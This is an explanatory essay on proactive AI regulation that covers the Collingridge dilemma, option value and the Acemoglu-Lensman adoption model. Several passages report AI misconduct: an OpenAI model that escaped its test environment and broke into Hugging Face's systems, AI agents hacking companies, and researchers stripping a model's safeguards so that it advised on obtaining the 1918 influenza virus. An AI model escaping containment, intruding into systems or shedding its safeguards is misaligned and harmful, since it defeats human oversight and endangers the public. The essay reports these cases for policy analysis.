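# Proactive Regulation of Computing and Artificial Intelligence: The Case for Acting Early and How It Compares with Reacting to Harm

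## What proactive regulation is and who has called for it

Proactive regulation is the practice of setting rules for a technology before its harms have happened or been proved. Lawyers also call it ex ante regulation. Reactive, or ex post, regulation follows a harm, usually through a penalty or a lawsuit. Buildings are subject to both: a city reviews the plans and can refuse a permit before work begins, and a tenant can sue the owner for damages after a collapse. In artificial intelligence (AI), the dispute is over how much to rely on early rules and how soon governments should write them.

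Proactive and reactive regulation are two ends of a scale. Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, is near the reactive end, although a company that expects to pay may take more care beforehand. Disclosure duties are more proactive, since they require a developer to publish test results or report accidents but leave it free to sell. An approval system goes further and prevents the developer from selling until a regulator agrees, as with new medicines. A ban prohibits sales altogether, either temporarily or permanently.

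Regulation can be proactive in when it is written, in when it applies, or both. Many building codes were written in the years after a fire or a collapse, yet they require a permit before construction begins. People who call for proactive AI regulation usually want rules that are written before the first disaster and that apply before a product reaches the public.

### Two default attitudes

The precautionary principle is the view that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing action against serious harm. It developed in environmental law, and its best-known wording is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. Supporters of stronger versions would make innovators prove that their products are safe. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin apply the principle to AI. They argue that nobody can yet know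 the technology's harms or benefits with certainty, and that this uncertainty is a reason for caution.

Supporters of permissionless innovation, the opposite default, hold that people should be free to build and sell new technologies without asking first, and that governments should deal with harms as they appear. The American policy writer Adam Thierer popularised the phrase in a 2014 book, using the commercial internet as his main example. Under this view, ordinary law still applies, so a person who uses a new tool to commit fraud is still liable.

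### Frontier models and compute thresholds

Many recent proposals would leave most software alone and regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, take this approach with colleagues in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). They describe frontier models as the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and want governments to scrutinize these most closely while sparing small, predictable models and low-risk academic research.

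A developer needs to know in advance whether a law covers its next model, but nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Lawmakers have therefore used compute thresholds, amounts of training computation, counted in operations, above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets one at 10^25 operations. A company can estimate how much computation its model will need from the number of chips it will use and the weeks they will run.

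The number of operations used in training is only a proxy for danger, and thresholds based on it go out of date as algorithms improve. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations to produce would take about a sixteenth as many three years later, well below the European threshold.

### The first calls, 2017 to 2020

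On 15 July 2017 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "a rare case where we need to be proactive in regulation". He wanted regulators to make every company stop and check that its systems were safe, because shareholders would object if one company slowed down alone. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, reported that Musk worried about job losses, but more about an AI system that could start a war with fake news, spoofed email accounts and false press releases. Musk argued that car accidents and faulty drugs had never threatened civilisation as a whole.

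Musk also explained why he expected governments to act too late. In the session transcribed in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he said that until people see robots killing people in the street, the danger seems "so ethereal" that they do not know how to react. His war scenario was hypothetical, and he supported it by citing his own access to the most advanced systems.

Brookings' 2020 essay *AI needs more regulation, not less* addressed software already in use. Companies were scoring job applicants from video recordings. According to the essay, no AI-specific law protected those applicants outside Illinois, and vendors offered no evidence that the scores measured anything relevant to the job. Police forces were using facial recognition although tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had found discriminatory effects. The essay proposed a national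 law on AI hiring tests and further rules sector by sector, but no single federal AI commission.

White House guidance of the time told agencies not to "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". Brookings countered that early rules can help an industry, and gave the example of credit cards. In 1974 Congress limited what cardholders owed for fraudulent charges. The card networks, which could no longer pass those losses on, built neural networks to detect fraud, one of the first commercial uses of the technology. The law was only loosely proactive, because it came early in the industry's life but after card companies had begun billing customers for fraud on lost and stolen cards.

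### Present and future harms

Musk and Brookings both wanted rules in advance, but they were concerned about different harms. Arbel and colleagues list discrimination, fraud and the loss of privacy as present harms. The potential future harms they list include mass unemployment, military uses, terrorism and threats to democracy. They separately discuss the danger of AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended, which in the worst case could threaten human existence.

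Evidence of present harms is available. For example, an investigator can run a hiring tool on matched applicants and count the rejections, and a rejected applicant can complain or sue. The argument for early rules in these cases is about scale, since one vendor's tool can reject applicants at many employers before a court rules on any case. Opponents can reply that discrimination and consumer law already cover the problem. If a new rule works badly, legislators can look at its results and amend it.

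Severe future harms have not happened yet, so there are no victims to count and no accident rate to measure. The argument for acting early against them depends on how likely such a harm is, how large it would be and whether anyone could undo it. Bengio and colleagues write that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". They don't quantify either, so the claim will persuade mainly readers who already accept that the harm could be vast and permanent. A person can consistently support strict rules for hiring software and reject this argument, or the reverse.

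What a government would regulate also depends on which harm it wants to prevent. Discrimination arises when somebody uses a system, and regulators already oversee employers, banks and the police. Arbel and colleagues want oversight of AI as a technology, including its research and development. They open with an experiment by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a model that Meta had trained with built-in safeguards at an estimated cost of $5 million. The researchers removed the safeguards with about $200 of further training. The model, which had refused to help a user obtain the 1918 influenza virus for release, then gave step-by-step advice.

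No rule for employers or banks would have prevented that. The law professors concede that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, so the experiment is better evidence of weak safeguards than of an imminent attack.

Bengio and colleagues argue that governments need not choose which of the two kinds of harm to address, because the mechanisms and solutions often overlap. That is plausible for incident reporting and outside audits, but less so for monitoring supercomputers, which they also recommend and which would do little for a rejected job applicant.

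### Calls since 2023

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They cited both near and distant harms, including propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of control over civilisation.

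Bengio, Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed the letter. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, other leaders of AI companies did not. Two months later, the heads of all the major companies signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but it did not call for restrictions.

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the development of AI models above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when necessary. He spoke about election manipulation and models that might copy themselves and escape their developers' control.

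*Managing extreme AI risks*, a paper by 25 authors, circulated that October and was published in *Science* in May 2024. It warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control. It called on governments to require incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development. Developers of frontier models would have to show that their plans kept risk within acceptable limits.

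Bengio and colleagues also proposed requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will progress could still agree on such a law. In a University of Oxford press release (2024), a co-author complained that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI companies. That September, Fortune (2024) reported another appeal by scientists who feared malicious use and loss of control. They wanted national authorities to respond to AI incidents and, eventually, an international body.

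In one of two petitions that followed in the autumn of 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They cited engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the difficulty of keeping AI systems under human control, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

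In October a second group called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. CyberScoop listed signatories as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama. No leader of an AI company had signed at that point.

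Company leaders themselves began asking for restraint in 2026. In June, the AI company Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human involvement.

By July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a plan for outside testing of frontier models before release, citing cyberattacks and biological weapons. They disagreed about who should be in charge, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) set out:

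- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, with voluntary reviews at first.
- Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, to certify countries and companies.

All three companies have the lawyers and technical staff to handle a complex certification process, and most startups do not. Critics therefore fear that such a process would entrench the largest firms, and support from those firms is weak evidence that a rule would serve the public.

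Later that month, more than 1,100 staff of frontier AI companies signed a narrower request, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They feared that capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that they wanted to make a slowdown possible and were not yet asking for one. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, two of the academics behind the *Science* paper, signed as vice-presidents at Meta and Google.

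Others wanted a longer delay or a ban. The nonprofit AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

On 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) describes Amodei's plan, which included common safety standards, to be agreed with the help of democratic governments. He also hoped for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he ranked among the hardest things to negotiate with rival states. President Trump pushed back against the idea of a slowdown, and competition with China and the pursuit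 of profit were also obstacles.

By then the people making these appeals could point to real incidents. Over the summer an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other companies had disclosed similar cases. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (3 September 2026) cited reports of AI agents hacking companies and warned that essential digital systems were at risk.

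On 13 October more than 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. They want developers to report every security incident involving a containment failure to that body, which would eventually make the reports public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Musk's example to the governors in 2017 was hypothetical, but the scientists were responding to break-ins that had already happened. They wanted rules in place before an attack did far more damage to critical infrastructure.

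## Why a technology becomes harder to control as it spreads

People who want early rules for AI assume that by the time a harm is obvious, the technology behind it will be difficult to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, made the best-known argument for this view in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

### The Collingridge dilemma

People can prevent a technology's unwanted effects only if they know that the effects exist or are coming and can still change the technology enough to avoid them. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. In a technology's early stages, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control. Once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

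Collingridge used the car as his example, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. By Collingridge's time, these effects were plain but change was difficult.

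Collingridge also studied the electricity industry. Planners made high forecasts of demand because they feared a shortage more than spare capacity, and they met those forecasts by building more large power stations of the kind they already had. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, so demand grew as predicted. Collingridge called this loop the hedging circle. It made further expansion look cheaper and safer than energy efficiency or smaller local plants, as Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

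The dilemma depends on assumptions about timing, knowledge and power, which Liebert and Schmidt (2010) separate in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*. They note that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as early or late. This makes the dilemma difficult to apply to AI, which is at several stages at once. Software that ranks social media posts is long established, while agents that carry out long tasks on their own are recent.

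### How a technology becomes entrenched

A technology becomes entrenched when users, investments and institutions come to depend on it, which makes it hard to change. Economists use the related term lock-in, which Foxon (2002) applied to institutions as well as machines in *Technological and institutional 'lock-in' as a barrier to sustainable innovation*. Entrenchment usually has several causes acting together.

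**Sunk investment.** If a rule makes expensive, specialised equipment useless, the owner has to write off its value. AI companies face this risk with data centres full of chips bought to train and run large models. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, lists physical infrastructure and supply chains among the mechanisms of entrenchment. A hedging circle could also develop if companies build for generous forecasts and then cut prices to fill the capacity.

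**Complementary products.** Croy describes Collingridge's central point as interdependence, meaning that changing one developed technology requires changing many others. For example, a company may sell a legal research tool that runs on another company's AI model, with prompts, tests and prices fitted to that model. If a regulator ordered the model withdrawn, the company would have to rebuild its tool, and the law firms that use it would have to change their procedures.

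**Network effects.** Some technologies become more useful to each person as more people adopt them. Open-weight AI models are an example. Anyone can download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Programmers write tools and adaptations for the most popular model families, which gives other programmers a reason to choose them too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats the choice between publishing weights and selling access through a company's own servers as an early decision with lasting effects on how people use and govern AI.

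**User dependence.** People also adjust their habits and skills to a technology. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) argue in *The Science Fiction Science Method* that societies have limited power to alter the effects of established technologies because behaviour, norms and institutions have formed around them. They cite social media as a case where earlier research might have helped. A welfare office that uses AI to automate its eligibility decisions may lose the caseworkers who could make them by hand. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) warn in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that such systems are hard to scrutinise and change once they are part of an institution.

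Companies that profit from a technology, and their employees, have a reason to oppose restrictions on it. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. Engineers with shares in an AI company and builders working on data centres have similar interests, although some AI staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the request for tools to slow development. The companies also hold much of the expertise a regulator would need.

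These causes make some parts of AI harder to change than others. A business can often switch from one model to another much faster than a country can replace its power stations. Entrenchment is therefore likely to make AI in general harder to remove than any particular model, and a rule that removed one dangerous model would cost far less than a rule that removed AI from offices.

### The pacing problem

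Legislatures add further delay. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe the pacing problem as legal institutions' structural inability to keep up with technological change, citing the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Lyria Bennett Moses. The writer Larry Downes stated the same idea as a law in 2009, that technology changes exponentially while "social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". According to the Technology Liberation Front (2018), Downes mostly welcomed the gap, unlike most scholars of technology policy.

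Laws take time to make. A legislature has to learn that a problem exists, agree on a text and, in many countries, pass it through two chambers. Regulators then write the details, and companies get time to comply. Much of this delay is deliberate, because it gives opponents and affected people time to find mistakes. Older laws also contain categories that new technology does not fit. Chesterman gives the example of maritime law, which long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, so lawmakers have to amend it before autonomous ships can sail.

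The EU's AI Act shows how long regulation can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. As Eguiluz and colleagues note, member states had until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal, to open regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for testing new systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, after the Act was proposed, and GPT-4 less than four months later. Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview in the first half of 2026 and had reached Claude Mythos 5.2 by November.

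Some laws take effect faster. A California senator introduced SB 53, a law on frontier models, in January 2025. The governor signed it that September, and its duties began on 1 January 2026. If a developer replaces its best model every six months, it would go through about two generations between the introduction of a law like California's and the start of its duties, and about ten for a law like the EU's.

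This comparison makes the problem look worse than it is for many rules. A law against fraud covers a new model on the day of its release without amendment. Delay does the most damage to rules that contain technical details, such as a compute threshold. Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed rules for a new technology may freeze early assumptions into law, so writing the details sooner would not fully solve the problem.

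A faster legislature would not remove the Collingridge dilemma either, because even a parliament that could pass a law in a day would have to decide whether it knew enough about the technology to regulate it.

### Costly to reverse or impossible to reverse

Removing an entrenched technology is usually possible but difficult. A government could close its country's data centres, for example, if it accepted the expense and the political consequences. A decision is strictly irreversible only when no amount of money or effort can restore the earlier situation.

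Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. The weights are a computer file, and while a developer keeps that file on its own servers, it can correct, restrict or withdraw the model for all users at once. After publication, the developer can remove the file from its website, but it cannot delete other people's copies or force them to install a correction. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability a month later, people who already have the model can still use it. They can also remove the safeguards, as researchers did with Meta's model.

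Once copies of a model's file have spread, no one can withdraw the model, but harm does not necessarily follow. Governments can still order websites to stop hosting the file, prosecute people who misuse it and protect likely targets. The largest models need expensive hardware, which limits who can run them. Some dangers also fade with time. A model that finds flaws in today's software will be less useful to attackers after companies repair those flaws, although instructions for producing a pathogen remain dangerous for longer.

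A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. Economists have built formal models of choices like this, where only one option can be reversed. Theft has the same effect as publication, so a developer that wants to preserve the choice also has to protect the weights from being stolen.

### Entrenched technologies that changed

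Despite the dilemma, regulators can sometimes control a technology after it has spread. Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that industrial democracies have reduced many environmental and safety risks from technologies already in wide use. For example, regulators made manufacturers clean up car exhaust after millions of dirty cars were on the road. In such cases the technology was often new, but it caused harm in a familiar way because chemists already understood the pollutants. Advocates of control often lost the early disputes, but their case became easier to win as the pollution grew and remedies improved.

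In 1925, as the United States was adopting leaded petrol, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that lead poisoning would develop unnoticed. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts his warning and the later phase-outs in Germany and the United Kingdom. In the 1970s the researcher Herbert Needleman analysed the milk teeth of thousands of children. Mike Sutton reports in a history of the fuel that teeth from districts with heavy traffic contained up to five times as much lead, and that the more exposed children scored four points lower on average in IQ tests. The Lead Industries Association asked Congress to abandon or delay legislation.

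A complementary product, the catalytic converter, helped to end the use of leaded petrol. Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol* explains that lead disabled these devices, which clean exhaust gases and became standard on cars. Carmakers who fitted them therefore needed unleaded petrol, whatever the fuel companies wanted, but leaded petrol still remained in use for about a century.

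This history partly contradicts Collingridge's account. A qualified scientist warned about the fuel before it was entrenched, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. Genus and Stirling describe how Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, dominated his field so thoroughly that his findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Early knowledge helps little if the people who have it cannot persuade those in power, or if one side supplies most of the experts.

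Parson disputes the optimistic reading, arguing that catching up counts as success only where there are no sudden collapses or irreversible damage. Even leaded petrol, which did its harm gradually, injured children whom no later rule could help. The same distinction applies to AI. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, an automated system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights, and the government stopped using it. Late correction can work for a system like that, though it does not compensate everyone affected. It would be far less adequate after an engineered pandemic.

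Parson also finds that societies have managed nuclear power and civil aviation well, partly because technically competent organisations run a limited number of facilities. A frontier model kept on its developer's own servers has some of that advantage, but loses it once the model is published. Parson's difficult cases include diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities, and general-purpose AI fits that description closely.

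### Staying correctable

Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable. He did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma, and concluded that people should prefer decisions they can correct. A decision is highly correctable, or corrigible, if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and fixing it costs little. He therefore favoured technologies with low fixed costs, short lead times and many small units rather than a few large ones, and wanted people to keep monitoring a technology after adopting it.

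Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly and neglect this remedy. On their reading, Collingridge wanted technology policy to proceed in small steps, with open disagreement among experts and a role for people whom decision-makers usually leave out. They also criticise him for not explaining how to identify the affected people or give them real influence, and argue that small steps may be too slow for a problem such as climate change.

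Collingridge accepted that keeping a technology correctable has a cost. Croy objects that nobody can estimate this cost early on. For example, a planner in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have budgeted for monitoring it. Judging whether flexibility is worth the cost also requires some idea of how serious the mistakes will be. Croy proposes including some correctable options among those under development. Liebert and Schmidt add that Collingridge's criteria, taken seriously, could stop new technologies altogether.

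Croy's objection is weaker for published weights than for cars. A developer knows before release that it cannot recall the weights, even if it has no idea what users will do with them. But the objection still applies when a government decides how long a delay is worthwhile, because it must first judge how dangerous the model might be.

That judgement requires some prediction, which Rahwan and colleagues think experiments can improve. They have tested people's reactions to technologies before they were widely available. One of their studies collected over 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They concede that people who imagine a future technology may behave differently from its eventual users.

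The dilemma alone does not justify strict early rules, because part of the dilemma is that governments know too little at that stage to choose them well. Eguiluz and colleagues use it to defend the AI Act as early but adaptable regulation, and their case depends on that adaptability. An early rule can also be a serious mistake. Chesterman cites the 2001 American moratorium on stem-cell research, after which the United States fell behind in the field.

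The argument does support early action that preserves the ability to act later. Governments could require developers to report incidents, or require public offices to keep staff who can work without an AI system. These measures have to come early, because a company under competitive pressure has little reason to pay for flexibility that mainly benefits others. The same reasoning supports requiring developers to test a frontier model before publishing its weights, since they can still publish them afterwards.

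Collingridge's argument gives less support to a permanent ban on publishing model weights. Developers could still withdraw their models under such a ban, but control would stay with a few large companies that have enormous fixed investments, the kind of arrangement he thought hardest to correct. Publishing weights gives users more suppliers and outside researchers more to examine, but the developer can no longer recall the model.

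## What economic models say about when to act

Economists have studied irreversible decisions since the 1970s. Since 2023, several have applied the same reasoning to AI, where publishing a model's weights is one such decision. They disagree about whether society should adopt AI slowly, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover its harms.

### Option value

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and the French economist Claude Henry separately studied decisions to build on wild land. The owner of a forest can put off clearing it but cannot restore it once it is cleared. If the owner expects to learn more about what the forest is worth, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, known as option value.

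The same reasoning applies to a school system deciding whether to replace its examiners with AI software. Once the examiners have left for other jobs, the school system cannot go back to using them. Suppose the software has a 70% chance of working well, which would be worth $10 million a year, and a 30% chance of harming students' education, which would cost $15 million a year. The decision covers two years, and for simplicity a dollar next year counts as much as a dollar now.

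- Adopting now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = $2.5 million a year, or $5 million over both years.
- Rejecting the software for good is worth nothing.
- Waiting a year, while a trial in another country shows whether the software works, brings in nothing at first. In the second year the schools adopt only if the trial went well, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = $7 million.

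An analyst doing an ordinary cost-benefit study would compare adopting now with never adopting and would recommend adopting now, even though waiting is worth $2 million more. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines option value as this difference between the expected value of waiting and that of the better immediate choice.

The result depends on the decision being permanent. If the schools could rehire their examiners at no cost, they would do best to adopt the software at once and keep it only if it worked, for a total of 2.5 + 7 = $9.5 million. The result also depends on the schools learning something while they wait. Without the foreign trial, they would face the same gamble a year later, with only one year of benefits left, worth $2.5 million.

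Companies face similar decisions when they consider building a specialised factory. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) connected the work on wild land to later research by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck on irreversible investment.

Option value can have a real but minor effect. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD chapter describes, option value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than how the researchers valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

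### A rule for adopting a dangerous technology

A government regulating AI must consider many industries at once, over decades. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model this problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Their model economy has many sectors, which in practice might include education, banking and the news media. Each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster.

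Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will turn out to have harmful uses, an event that Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. If a disaster happens, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage. Some can return to the old technology at once, but others are stuck with the new one permanently.

In the model, the planner is an imaginary government that wants the most output after subtracting damage. It decides whether each sector should switch by comparing this year's gain from switching with the expected loss from getting stuck.

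Switching to the new technology raises the sector's output this year by αQN − QO, where QN and QO are the quality of the new and old technologies and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The probability of a disaster this year is about μλ, where μ is the planner's current belief that a disaster is coming at all and λ is the rate at which it would then arrive. The probability that the sector cannot switch back is η.

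A stuck sector loses everything the old technology would have produced. It also suffers damage of δQN a year while still producing αQN. These losses continue for ever, so the planner needs their value today. A stream of money that grows at rate g, discounted at rate ρ, is worth its current size divided by ρ − g. The planner therefore adopts the technology in a sector when

αQN − QO > μλη × [QO/(ρ − gO) + (δ − α)QN/(ρ − gN)]

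where gO and gN are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. Dividing both sides by QN, and writing q for the logarithm of QN/QO, turns QO/QN into e^(−q). Solving for the damage at which the planner is indifferent, L, gives the rule:

(L − α)/(ρ − gN) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gO)

A sector should adopt the new technology if its damage δ is below the threshold L. L rises as the new technology improves relative to the old one and as the planner becomes less worried about a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the rule with the values below.

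| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of the sector's output | From 1 to 5, spread evenly across sectors |
| α | How well the new technology suits a sector | 1 |
| q | The new technology's lead in quality (log scale) | 0 at the start, then growing by gN − gO a year |
| μ | Belief that a disaster is coming | 0.2 at the start |
| λ | Yearly arrival rate of a disaster, if one is coming | 0.05, an average wait of 20 years |
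| η | Probability that a sector cannot switch back | 0.5 |
| ρ | Discount rate | 0.04 |
| gO | Growth rate of the old technology | 0.02 |
| gN | Growth rate of the new technology | 0.026 or 0.038 |

The belief μ falls while no disaster occurs. If one were coming, it would probably arrive within a few decades, so each year without one is evidence that the technology is safe. By Bayes's rule, μ changes at the rate −λμ(1 − μ), so after t years without a disaster, the odds of one are multiplied by e^(−λt). The odds start at 1 to 4 and fall to about 1 to 11, a probability of 8%, after 20 years. After 40 years, the probability is 3%.

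### How long the planner waits

The rule can be worked through for year 30 with the lower growth rate. By then μ has fallen to 0.053 and q has risen to 0.18, so e^(−q) is 0.835. The first term on the right-hand side is 0.165/(0.053 × 0.05 × 0.5), or about 125, and the second is 0.835/0.02, or about 42. The difference of 83, multiplied by ρ − gN = 0.014, is 1.16, so L is 2.16. Damages run evenly from 1 to 5, so the sectors below this threshold make up (2.16 − 1)/4 = 29% of the economy. The same calculation for other years gives these results:

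| | gN = 2.6% | gN = 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| First sector adopts | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Adoption in year 20 | 3% | 5% |
| Adoption in year 30 | 29% | 14% |
| Adoption in year 40 | 78% | 30% |
| Last sector adopts | Year 43 | Year 59 |

The model's growth rates come from a McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to annual US growth. For the initial probability of disaster, Acemoglu and Lensman doubled the 10% median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts to include lesser disasters. They simply assumed the size of the damage and the chance of getting stuck.

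The dates are sensitive to these choices. If the initial probability were 10%, the slower-growing technology would reach its first sector in year 12 and its last in year 32. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the parameters, so the table is not a reliable timetable for AI. The dates are less informative than the overall pattern, in which adoption stays very low for a long time and accelerates only when the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

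Their most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. In their example, faster growth widens the new technology's lead, so the first sectors adopt in year 9 instead of year 18. But the damage also grows with the technology. At a discount rate of 4%, permanent damage that starts at $1 a year and grows at 2.6% has a present value of $71. If it grows at 3.8%, the present value is $500. From about year 22, the effect of faster growth on damage outweighs its effect on the technology's lead. Delay also sacrifices relatively little when growth is fast, because most of the benefits are far in the future and a short wait leaves them almost intact.

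In the version published in 2024, Acemoglu and Lensman state the conditions more carefully. The result requires the damage to be large and to grow in proportion to the technology's productivity. An appendix to the working paper shows that the result reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. One example would be a customer-service system that sometimes misleads people but is still useful overall. Faster growth would be a reason to adopt such a system sooner. The paradox is therefore relevant to AI that could cause far more harm than good, and much less relevant to ordinary business software.

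### Why firms adopt too early

Firms make the same comparison as the planner, but they count only the damage they expect to bear. They may escape the rest because, for instance, victims cannot trace the harm to them. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming that each firm bears the square root of the social damage, so a firm in a sector with damage of 4 counts only 2. With the lower growth rate, firms would have adopted the technology in 92% of sectors by year 30, compared with 29% under the planner. The last sector would adopt in about year 31, twelve years earlier than the planner would choose.

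Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so they would be among the first to use the technology when they should be among the last.

A government could correct both problems by taxing the use of the technology separately in each sector, with each tax equal to the expected damage that firms ignore. The formula is μλη(δ − γ)QN/(ρ − gN), where γ is the damage the firm bears. For the sector with damage of 4, the tax would start at 71% of output and fall to 19% by year 30 as a disaster came to seem less likely. To set these taxes, the government would have to know the potential damage in every sector, which nobody knows for a new technology.

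A single tax rate for the whole economy requires less information, but it can only delay adoption, not change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. It achieves the best outcome only if the sectors that are most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to their own firms. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider what they call a regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors may use the technology freely and high-damage sectors must wait until a set date. This differs from the supervised testing environments of the same name in EU law.

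They prove that if firms everywhere ignore some of the damage, at least one such sandbox is better than no regulation. Combining a sandbox with a uniform tax generally works better than either policy alone. The proof does not show which sandbox a government should choose, and a badly designed one could hold back a harmless industry for decades.

### Learning, risk and rivals

In this model the planner learns just by letting time pass. With the lower growth rate, no sector uses the technology for 18 years, yet the probability the planner assigns to a disaster falls from 20% to 9% over that period. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is fully rolled out. That is reasonable when some use or testing is under way, but it is hard to see how anyone would discover the effects of AI tutors on children if no school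 had them. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may help people learn about the risk or may increase it.

The planner is also neutral towards risk, so a loss of $1 trillion matters as much as a gain of $1 trillion. Most people would give more weight to the loss, particularly if it left society much poorer, and a planner who did the same would normally be more cautious. The economist Charles Jones found in a separate model that whether to use a possibly fatal AI depends crucially on how risk-averse society is.

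The model also stops working if the new technology grows as fast as the discount rate, 4% a year in the example, because its future benefits would then be infinite. It therefore cannot represent a world in which AI raises growth far above that level, as some forecasters expect.

Most importantly for policy, the model has no rival country. The planner controls the whole economy, so nobody else adopts the technology if the planner waits. How much a rival matters depends on the harm. A country that keeps AI out of its own schools protects its pupils whatever its rivals do, and can learn from their experience without taking the risk. But if the danger is an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control, delay in one country gives little protection from a developer in another. The country that waits could also fall behind economically or militarily, which the formula leaves out.

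### Learning by using the technology

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the probability of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it.

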